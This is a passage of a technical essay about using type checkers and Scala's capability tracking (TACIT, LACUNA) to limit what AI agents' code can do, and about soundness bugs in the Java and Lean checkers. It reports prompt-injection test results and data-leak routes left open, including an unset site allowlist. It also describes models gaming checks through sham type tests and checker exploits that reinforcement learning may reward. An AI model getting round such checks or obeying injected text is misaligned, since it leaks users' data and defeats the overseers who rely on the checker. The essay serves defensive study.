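const data: unknown = JSON.parse(text);
return data.order;   // rejected
```

Testing every field of an order by hand is tedious, so programmers often use a validation library such as Zod. They describe the expected data once:

```typescript
const Message = z.object({
  order: z.object({ prices: z.array(z.number()), coupon: z.string() }),
});
return Message.parse(data).order;
```

When the program runs, `parse` throws an error if the prices are text or the coupon is missing. TypeScript works out the static type from the same description, so the type and the check always match. This restores the run-time check that erasure removed, but only for data that passes through `parse`. An agent that writes the description can also make it too loose.

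The checker forces the program to test an `unknown` value, but the test can be a sham:

```typescript
function isOrder(x: unknown): x is Order {
  return true;   // accepted
}
```

The return type `x is Order` lets the checker treat `x` as an `Order` whenever the function returns true. TypeScript doesn't verify that the function body establishes this, so the function is an unchecked assertion without the keyword `as`. A team can ban such functions with a custom lint rule or allow them only in files that a person reviews.

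### Rust's ban on unsafe code

Rust comes closer to a checked subset because its designers put the dangerous operations behind one keyword. Rust Reference's *Unsafety* lists what code can't do without it, including following a raw pointer (a memory address that the compiler doesn't track) and calling a function marked as unsafe. A project can rule out these operations in its own code with one line:

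```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

The compiler then rejects the earlier call to `get_unchecked`, which read a list element without checking that it existed. Later code can't lift the ban, though it could if the line used `deny`. The ban doesn't cover the libraries the project uses, and even Rust's standard list type contains unsafe code.

| Restriction | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
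| TypeScript's `strict` | Unannotated parameters that become `any`, unnoticed missing values | Written `any`, assertions, suppression comments |
| Lint rules | Written and hidden `any`, assertions, suppression comments | False type tests, second names for lists, wrong library declarations |
| Run-time validation | Wrong types in data that reaches the validator | Data that bypasses it, loose descriptions |
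| Rust's `forbid(unsafe_code)` | Unsafe operations in the project's own code | Unsafe code in libraries |

All four are about whether values match their types or whether memory stays intact, and none limits what a program does to the outside world. A safe Rust program can delete every file its user owns, and a TypeScript payment function that passes every lint rule can still send the shop's customer list to a stranger.

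### Capabilities and capture sets

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses types to restrict such effects. Its system, TACIT, sits between an AI agent and its tools. To read a file or contact a website, the agent writes a short Scala program, and the compiler checks the program before it runs.

The method depends on capabilities, which are values that permit the code holding them to do something, such as write to a particular file. In most languages, any function can open a file by naming it, but a function in TACIT needs the capability, and its type records that it uses one.

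Suppose `outbox` is a file that the agent may write to. Here are two functions with their types:

```scala
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase             // String -> String
(s: String) => { outbox.write(s); s }    // String ->{outbox} String
```

The names in braces are the function's capture set, the capabilities it may use. The first function's capture set is empty, which makes it pure, meaning that it can compute a result but can't affect anything else. A third notation, `String => String`, allows any capabilities at all. A function with a smaller capture set can stand in for one with a larger set, but not the other way round. Writing <: for "can be used as":

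String -> String  <:  String ->{outbox} String  <:  String => String

TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`. Agent code can't take the data out. It can only pass in a function through `map`, whose parameter has the pure type `T -> U`:

```scala
val customers = readClassified("customers.txt")
customers.map(s => s.toUpperCase)             // accepted
customers.map(s => { outbox.write(s); s })    // rejected
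```

The second call fails because the function's capture set is {outbox} and `map` requires an empty one. The argument that classified data can't leak this way has four steps:

1. Agent code can reach the data only by passing a function to `map` or a similar method.
2. That function must be pure, so it holds no capability.
3. Every effect on the outside world requires a capability.
4. Agent code can't forge a capability or hide one from its type.

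The function can therefore do nothing with the data except compute a result, and `map` wraps the result in `Classified` again.

Printing also counts as an effect, because the model reads what its programs print. If agent code prints a classified value, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while a separate channel shows the contents to the user. The agent can also pass classified text to a second, trusted model running locally, whose answer comes back wrapped as classified, so it can have a confidential contract summarised for the user without reading the contract or the summary.

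Capture sets also stop agent code from keeping a permission to use later. TACIT grants access to a folder for one block of code. If the block tries to return a function that reads a file there, the function's type must include the folder's capability. That capability doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

### The six restrictions of safe mode

An unchecked cast would break the fourth step, since it could relabel `String ->{outbox} String` as a pure function. Scala therefore has a safe mode, which Mazur, in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, describes as an experimental subset for agent-written and other untrusted code. Scala's *Safe Mode*, the reference page for the feature, gives six restrictions:

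1. No unchecked casts or pattern matches, which could drop a capability from a type.
2. Nothing from `caps.unsafe`, a module for turning off capability tracking.
3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which silence the compiler.
4. No run-time reflection.
5. Capture checking always on, including for changes to stored data. TACIT also makes the compiler track values that may be null.
6. No global objects or functions unless their own implementation is safe.

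The last restriction deals with libraries, which the TypeScript and Rust rules don't cover. Safe code can call a library if its author compiled it in safe mode, or if a programmer reviewed it and marked it `@assumeSafe`. In one of Scala's examples, agent code can call a mail function that asks the user to approve each message, but not the ordinary mailer behind it. The software company VirtusLab points out in its introduction to safe mode that agent code can't use `@assumeSafe` itself, because it could then exempt its own work.

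### The model as a possible attacker

TACIT's threat model includes the cloud-hosted model as a possible attacker, even one deliberately working for someone who wants the data. It also classes as untrusted the agent's software, all the code the agent submits, and any text the agent reads from files, websites or tools. That text may contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted to redirect the agent. TACIT doesn't stop a model from obeying one, but the code the model writes in response still has to pass the compiler.

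Odersky and colleagues tested this on a sample project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and internal documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, some of which posed as system messages or supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. Another 11 tasks had no injection because the user's own request was the attack, for instance by posing as an administrator. Each model attempted all 131 combinations twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text:

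| Model | Leaks, wrapped | Leaks, plain text | Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | Ordinary tasks completed, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks came from the malicious requests. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of those 11 tasks and in only 3 of the 120 trials with injections. Sonnet resisted every injection without help from the types. It completed fewer tasks when secrets were in plain text, partly because it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

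A true leak rate of about 2% could still produce 131 trials without a leak. The four-step argument is better evidence because it covers programs that nobody tried. The trials also used only attacks designed to persuade the model, not to exploit a flaw in the compiler or the library. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026) mentions projects that used frontier AI to find exploits against TACIT, but gives no results.

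The team also ran AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, office work, chat and travel. With the models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, one attack in 1,926 trials counted as successful. It had planted a recommendation for another hotel in public reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but the test counted the attack as a success because the agent quoted the reviews to the user.

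Odersky and colleagues compared these results with published ones for CaMeL, which runs programs in a restricted form of Python and tracks untrusted data as they run. They describe the two systems' task scores as comparable, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks in all four areas. The largest gap was in office work, where TACIT completed 52.9% of tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini, the results were mixed, and CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks.

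### Whether typed actions make agents less capable

On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models handled airline and retail requests either by writing typed Scala or by making standard tool calls. Typed Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Odersky and colleagues credit the structured results and the compiler's error messages. Depending on the model and the type of request, 0.32% to 7.93% of the programs needed retries, usually only one or two.

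On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved about 125 through TACIT and 130 with its normal tools. Odersky and colleagues suggest that such work relies more on command-line habits that are awkward to express in TACIT's library.

### What the verdict covers

TACIT meets the conditions for an independent check better than a type checker does in an ordinary project, because the harness designer writes the types of the library functions, the agent can't change the compiler's settings, and the property being checked comes from neither the agent nor its task. Repeated attempts also do less damage. A payment function that an agent has edited until TypeScript accepts it may still be wrong, but a Scala program edited until TACIT accepts it no longer has the forbidden leak, whatever the agent was trying to do.

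But the property concerns only what the code is allowed to do, and Odersky and colleagues list correctness as a non-goal. In the airline tests, the agent can call `cancelReservation` with any text as the reservation number. It could cancel the wrong customer's flight with code that type-checks and uses only the permissions it was given.

TACIT also checks only the programs through which the agent acts. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent edited other people's software by writing text into files. The Scala compiler checks the instruction to write the file but treats the code being written as plain text. An agent could use a safe Scala program to save the TypeScript function that pays the courier instead of the supplier. A team that wants both protections needs a harness for the agent's actions and a separate check on the code it delivers.

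### What stays trusted and what stays open

The trusted base includes the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs accepted programs, the local model and every module marked `@assumeSafe`. A bug in any of these can break the guarantee. The core of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say safe mode needs a further argument to show that it provides the guarantees claimed for it.

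According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's own documentation, users should disable the agent's built-in file, command-line and web tools, because an agent that keeps them can act without writing any Scala. In that version, a text search for forbidden patterns enforced the safe subset while the compiler's safe mode was still under development. The same page already reported the experiments, so they may have relied partly on the text search. A newer copy, Glama's *TACIT*, lists safe mode as on by default.

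Several routes remain open by design:

- **Exceptions:** Pure functions can still throw errors, and an error message could contain a secret. Tracking every possible division by zero or memory shortage in types would be impractical, so TACIT catches errors at run time and hides their contents. As a side effect, a failed operation on classified data can look to the agent like a success.
- **Timing:** A function could run longer when a secret begins with a certain letter, and so reveal something about it.
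- **External programs:** Once agent code starts another program, such as a build tool, Scala's types no longer apply to what that program does.
- **Damage to secrets:** `Classified` keeps data confidential but doesn't protect it from changes. By default, an agent can overwrite the file that determines who may log in to a machine, unless the user turns off writing to classified files.

Permissions can also be wider than the user realises. Agent code names the websites it wants to contact, and the user can set an outer list of permitted sites. If the user sets none, only the agent's own list applies. The newer version also lets agent code send classified data to a permitted site while the data is still wrapped. As documented, without an outer list, this would let an agent name an attacker's site and send the data there without a type error. Setting the outer list closes this route, but the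 harness designer is responsible for doing so because the compiler does not.

### Checking each action as the program runs

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, builds the model call into the program. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type T. When the program reaches that point, a model writes code to produce the value, and the compiler checks the code as if a programmer had written it there. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the model gets the error message and tries again.

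LACUNA prevents some half-finished actions. Suppose a model writes code that deducts an invoice from the shop's balance and then returns text where the program needs a number. Plain Python would make the deduction before the mistake caused a problem, but LACUNA rejects both lines before either runs. It can't undo a deduction if accepted code fails later for another reason, such as a lost connection.

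The compiler behaved as intended on about 400 test programs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, it rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, and the model answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. On τ²-bench, the same model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% using ordinary tool calls. That 14-point drop is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues call the result "on par". The score of a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 33.2% to 29.1%. The compiler rejected 89% of its code for telecom tasks, so most of its turns there achieved nothing.

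These results show that a typed harness can reduce performance considerably if the model handles the language or workflow poorly. They don't contradict TACIT's small gains on the same benchmark, since the models and design differ.

In the AgentDojo tests, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, but attacks succeeded in eight of its 1,898 trials, compared with one of TACIT's 1,926. Zhao and colleagues note that the compiler can't stop an attacker who persuades a model to misuse a permission its task requires.

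### When the model chooses the types

In the main experiment in *TypePilot*, one copy of a model wrote a Scala program without types fixed in advance, a second looked for security weaknesses, and a third rewrote the program using types to remove them. Sternfeld and colleagues tried this with three open coding models on five tasks prone to injection attacks, in which a user's input smuggles in commands or web code. By their manual assessment, 1 of the 15 original programs resisted injection. When the prompt simply asked for safe, well-typed code, 6 of 15 did. With the three-step process, 14 did, although one of those didn't compile and work correctly.

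The gain may not be due to the types, because the process also included a search for weaknesses, which the simpler prompts did not. One of the rewritten programs shows how a model's types can look stricter than they are. Its file search function accepts only a `ValidFilename`, which a separate function creates after checking that the name contains only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. But the class behind `ValidFilename` has a public constructor, so other code can write `new Filename(...)` with any text and skip the check. An agent that writes both the type and the code using it can take that shortcut, and the compiler will accept it.

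### The costs of restriction

A stricter checker rejects useful code more often. In one of TACIT's examples, an agent wrote a harmless function to print the first five lines of a file. The compiler rejected the call because the function's parameter needed the type `FileEntry^` but had the type `FileEntry`, which doesn't allow capabilities. The fix is to add one character, but the agent has to understand the error to find it.

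People have to write the harness, too. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new subject, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more to describe its tools. Programmers can reuse that work, and agents can draft some of it for people to review. Existing libraries are harder to use, because someone has to either recompile each one in safe mode or review and wrap it. A JavaScript project may depend on hundreds of libraries that nobody will examine this way.

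Odersky and colleagues regard Scala 3 as the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, so teams working in TypeScript or Python have no equivalent to switch on. They can instead run agents in a sandbox, which limits the files and websites a process may use. A sandbox can't detect that data from a permitted file is being sent to a permitted website, the leak that `Classified` is meant to catch. But it restricts programs in any language, including the external programs that escape Scala's checks.

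Confidentiality also makes agents less useful. VirtusLab warns against classifying too much data, because agents are valuable largely for reading people's files and messages and acting on what they find.

A total ban can also push an agent towards escape hatches that are harder to see. A reviewer can search for `any`, but a false type test like `isOrder` looks like careful programming. In Pohle's work on old JavaScript, most of the agents' suppressions were necessary. Without them, the agents would have had to leave the type errors in place, change working code or find a less visible way to silence the checker. For code like that, a team could allow labelled exceptions, as long as someone other than the agent approves each one.

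## When the checker itself has a bug

A team can forbid every escape hatch and still accept bad code if the checking itself fails. The typing rules may be unsound, so that even a checker that implements them correctly accepts programs it should reject. The rules may be sound, but the checker may implement them incorrectly. Or the checker may work correctly, but the tools around it may mislead the user or never run it. A second checker can catch bugs in the first one's implementation, but it will accept the same bad programs if it follows the same unsound rules.

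### Unsound rules in Java and Scala

Java's type rules were unsound for 12 years before anyone noticed. This was an accident, whereas TypeScript's unsoundness is deliberate. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) gives short programs in both languages that turn a value of any type into any other type without a cast.

The Java program uses a type whose values serve as evidence. A value of this type can exist only if there is some type X that fits between two others, T and U. Writing <: for "can be used as", as before:

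T <: X <: U

If a variable has this type, the checker lets a T be used as a U. When T is a whole number and U is text, no X fits, so nobody can construct the evidence. But Java's `null`, the value for "nothing here", belongs to every such type. The program can therefore store `null` in the variable, and the checker lets a whole number be used as text even though the evidence doesn't exist.

The program stops with an error when it runs, because Java's compiler inserts run-time casts for compatibility with code from before 2004. In *Java is Unsound*, Tate calls this good luck. Without those casts, an attacker could use the flaw to reach raw memory and inject code.

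Researchers had already proved Java's type system sound several times. Tate explains that the proofs were correct but covered a simplified Java without `null`.

The Java 8 compiler accepted the program. Eclipse's compiler and an early Java 9 compiler rejected it, but only because they happened to solve the type constraints in a different order. Both accepted another program that broke the rules in a similar way.

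### Proofs as programs

Proof assistants are the strongest test of whether a checker can replace trust in an author. Their designers keep the part that must be trusted small, and mathematicians may accept a proof on the checker's word without reading it. In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, which is possible because Lean has dependent types. Here is a small one:

```lean
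theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The type is the statement that n + 0 = n for any natural number n. The program is `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself. Lean's definition of addition makes n + 0 evaluate to n, so both sides are the same and `rfl` has the required type.

The kernel, a small type checker, makes that decision. People and models usually write proofs in a more convenient form, which Lean's front end translates into complete programs for the kernel. A mistake in the translation should do no harm, because the kernel will reject a program that doesn't have the theorem's type.

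A mistake in the kernel is much worse. Lean's type `False` has no values and represents a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one program of type `False` can be made to accept any theorem. Amin and Tate's conversion function is the Java equivalent, because once a program can turn any type into any other, type annotations no longer guarantee anything.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

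On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious proof could exploit the bug to make the kernel accept `False`. Lean (2026) explains that the attack required code running in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain code that runs this way while Lean processes them, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

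For this reason, Lean's guidance distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from proofs designed to mislead. It recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as data, and checks the data outside the sandbox, where the proof's own code can't interfere. The bug fixed on 22 July didn't affect comparator.

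On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, and 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid and exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel.

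On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to the project's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. They classed it as a bug in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. They released the fix the same day in version 4.32.2. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry for the bug in a public register of security vulnerabilities, lists every earlier version as affected.

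The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but only in a copy about a week out of date. The two kernels had unrelated bugs. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had left out, but the old copy left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Lean's was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models had become strong enough to find them.

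Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel and related code. They describe five of these, including the two July fixes, as repairs to soundness faults, and a sixth as a possible soundness fix. Two of the five faults affected comparator when it ran without an outside checker such as nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that the official kernel in 4.33.0 still accepted another invalid proof of `False`. Kernels that independently built the relevant part rejected the proof, and the developers have since fixed the bug in the official kernel.

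In 2026, people working with Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post prompted by the false Collatz proof, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

### Correct kernels with faulty tools around them

A kernel can't reject a proof it never receives. In 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reports that at least three of the model's published proofs were false successes. Each used a command that leaves a gap in the proof. Lean should have warned about the gap, but a bug in its front end suppressed the warning and dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel. DeepSeek's test detected no error and counted the proofs as correct.

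Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the bug, although perhaps nobody had known about it. Rute also worked through which extra checks would have exposed the false proofs. Building the whole project would not have helped. The tool lean4checker sends finished proofs through the kernel again, but it would not have helped on its own because there was no finished proof to send. Checking which axioms the theorem depended on would have worked, but only because Lean would have found no such theorem. The effect on DeepSeek's results was probably small, as Rute expected its score on one standard benchmark to fall by a single problem.

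The compiler can also be at fault. Lean can speed up some proofs by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug the security company found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text operation gave an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's genuine formal proof.

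Anyone who listed the short proof's axioms would have seen an extra one, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler. The July kernel bug was harder to spot because the resulting proof of `False` depended on no axioms. Checking the axiom list therefore doesn't expose every fault in the trusted base.

### Rare bugs and capable authors

Suppose a kernel bug affects one in a billion of the proofs that people write in good faith. A mathematician who writes 10,000 proofs has about a one in 100,000 chance of encountering it, so the bug hardly matters in ordinary use. But an author looking for a way past the kernel doesn't choose proofs at random, so the risk then depends on how hard the bug is to find. Tate makes the same point about Java in response to the objection that no programmer would write such strange code. Tate replies that soundness is a security guarantee, so what matters is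 whether someone could write it.

Code can exploit a checker's bug even when its author isn't malicious. If reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever the checker accepts, the model will learn to reuse any bug it finds. A participant in the discussion of DeepSeek's proofs expected this of every model trained that way, because to the model an exploit is just a correct proof. They advised laboratories to use the safest available proof checking in the training process itself, even if it was slower.

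How much an acceptance shows then depends on the task. Let p be the chance that a model produces a valid proof, and e the chance that it produces one that exploits a bug. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is:

p / (p + e)

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 0.1% chance of getting an invalid proof accepted by exploiting a kernel bug. On a routine exercise where it has a 90% chance of finding a valid proof, about 99.9% of accepted proofs are valid. On a very hard problem where that chance is also 0.1%, only half are. If the statement is false, there is no valid proof to find, so every accepted proof exploits the bug. The kernel's acceptance therefore deserves much less trust when the result is astonishing, even though the bug is the same. Likewise, an agent that can easily meet a typing requirement has little reason to search for a compiler bug, but one given an impossible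 requirement has no other way to pass.

Kumar's false proof was public for three days before someone reported the bug, and Trail of Bits told the developers about the bug it found. These are only the exploits people have caught so far, so they can't show how many have gone unnoticed.

### How independent several checkers are

Defenders of proof assistants have three good replies: the kernel is small enough to study closely, other people can write their own kernels, and bugs are fixed quickly. After Trail of Bits reported the bug it had found, the developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part in about three hours and corrected the remaining mismatch in five days. But fast repair doesn't shorten the time a bug goes undiscovered. If the vulnerability register is right, the July bug had been in Lean from the start.

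Separate kernels can also reveal bugs before anyone exploits them. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) argues that disagreement between kernels exposes faults that neither would catch alone. A false proof can get past two kernels only if it exploits a bug in each, as the false Collatz proof did. Such a proof is much harder to find, provided the kernels don't share their bugs.

In February, Breitner (2026) counted three serious, complete kernels for Lean: the official one, nanoda, and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean. But Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel's code and "not really an independent implementation". It had the July bug too, so it did not provide a separate check against that bug.

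Lean4lean is written in Lean, so people can prove things about it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. That work uncovered one soundness bug, and the parts without a proof can still contain others.

By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust and COBOL. The site runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen rejected all 97, 12 accepted none but declined or failed to finish some, and nine accepted at least one.

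Those nine results allow a rough test of independence. Six of the checkers accepted the same invalid proof, although they had accepted only 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 invalid proofs each. If each checker's mistakes fell at random among the 97 tests, the expected number of tests that fool all six would be:

97 × (2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) / 97⁶ ≈ 0.00000017

That is about one chance in six million, so the mistakes were clearly not independent. Shared code probably explains part of it, since the six include two pairs with similar names (nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, metalean-slow and metalean-fast). Some proofs are also harder to judge than others, and programmers working separately can overlook the same difficult case. The number of entries therefore overstates the protection they provide. Some are openly modified copies, such as the experimental checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, which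 began as nanoda.

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected the full set. This is reassuring about known bugs, but their developers can see the tests and fix whatever fails, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about undiscovered bugs.

### Ordinary compilers

The compilers that check everyday code are harder to trust than Lean's kernel. They are much larger, they change constantly to support new features, and few have a complete soundness proof for the implementation to follow. Formal modelling uncovered the five soundness bugs in Static Python as a byproduct, before anyone had used a capable AI system to search for more.

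It is also harder to verify a type checker's result with a second checker. Lean can export a finished proof as data, and any kernel can check it regardless of how the author found it. TypeScript's output contains no types, so a second checker would have to start from the source and repeat all the inference. Python has several type checkers, including Pyrefly and ty, but they differ in how they infer types. When two disagree, the cause may be a design choice rather than a bug, so a team would have to investigate each case.

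Compiler bugs are not the main worry for most TypeScript and Python projects, because writing `any` bypasses the checker without anyone having to find a bug. Bugs matter more once a team has closed the easy routes, for example by banning unsafe code in Rust or using Scala's safe mode. TACIT's guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, so Scala's history is relevant. However, Amin and Tate's Scala program needs a `null` that its type doesn't declare, and TACIT makes the compiler track values that may be null.

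Teams can borrow some habits from Lean's users. The server that makes the deciding check should run a current version, since only an old version of nanoda accepted the false Collatz proof. When a soundness fix comes out, the team should also recheck existing code. This is easy in Lean, where, by the arena's figures, the official kernel takes 34 minutes of computing time to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest checker takes about one minute. A software team can usually rebuild its own project just as easily, but programs it has already shipped will still contain any errors the old compiler missed.

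Defences that don't depend on the type checker still work when it fails. Java's run-time casts stopped Amin and Tate's program after the compiler had accepted it. A sandbox would limit the files an agent's program could reach even if a compiler bug let the program hide a capability. TypeScript erases its types, so it has no equivalent of Java's casts.
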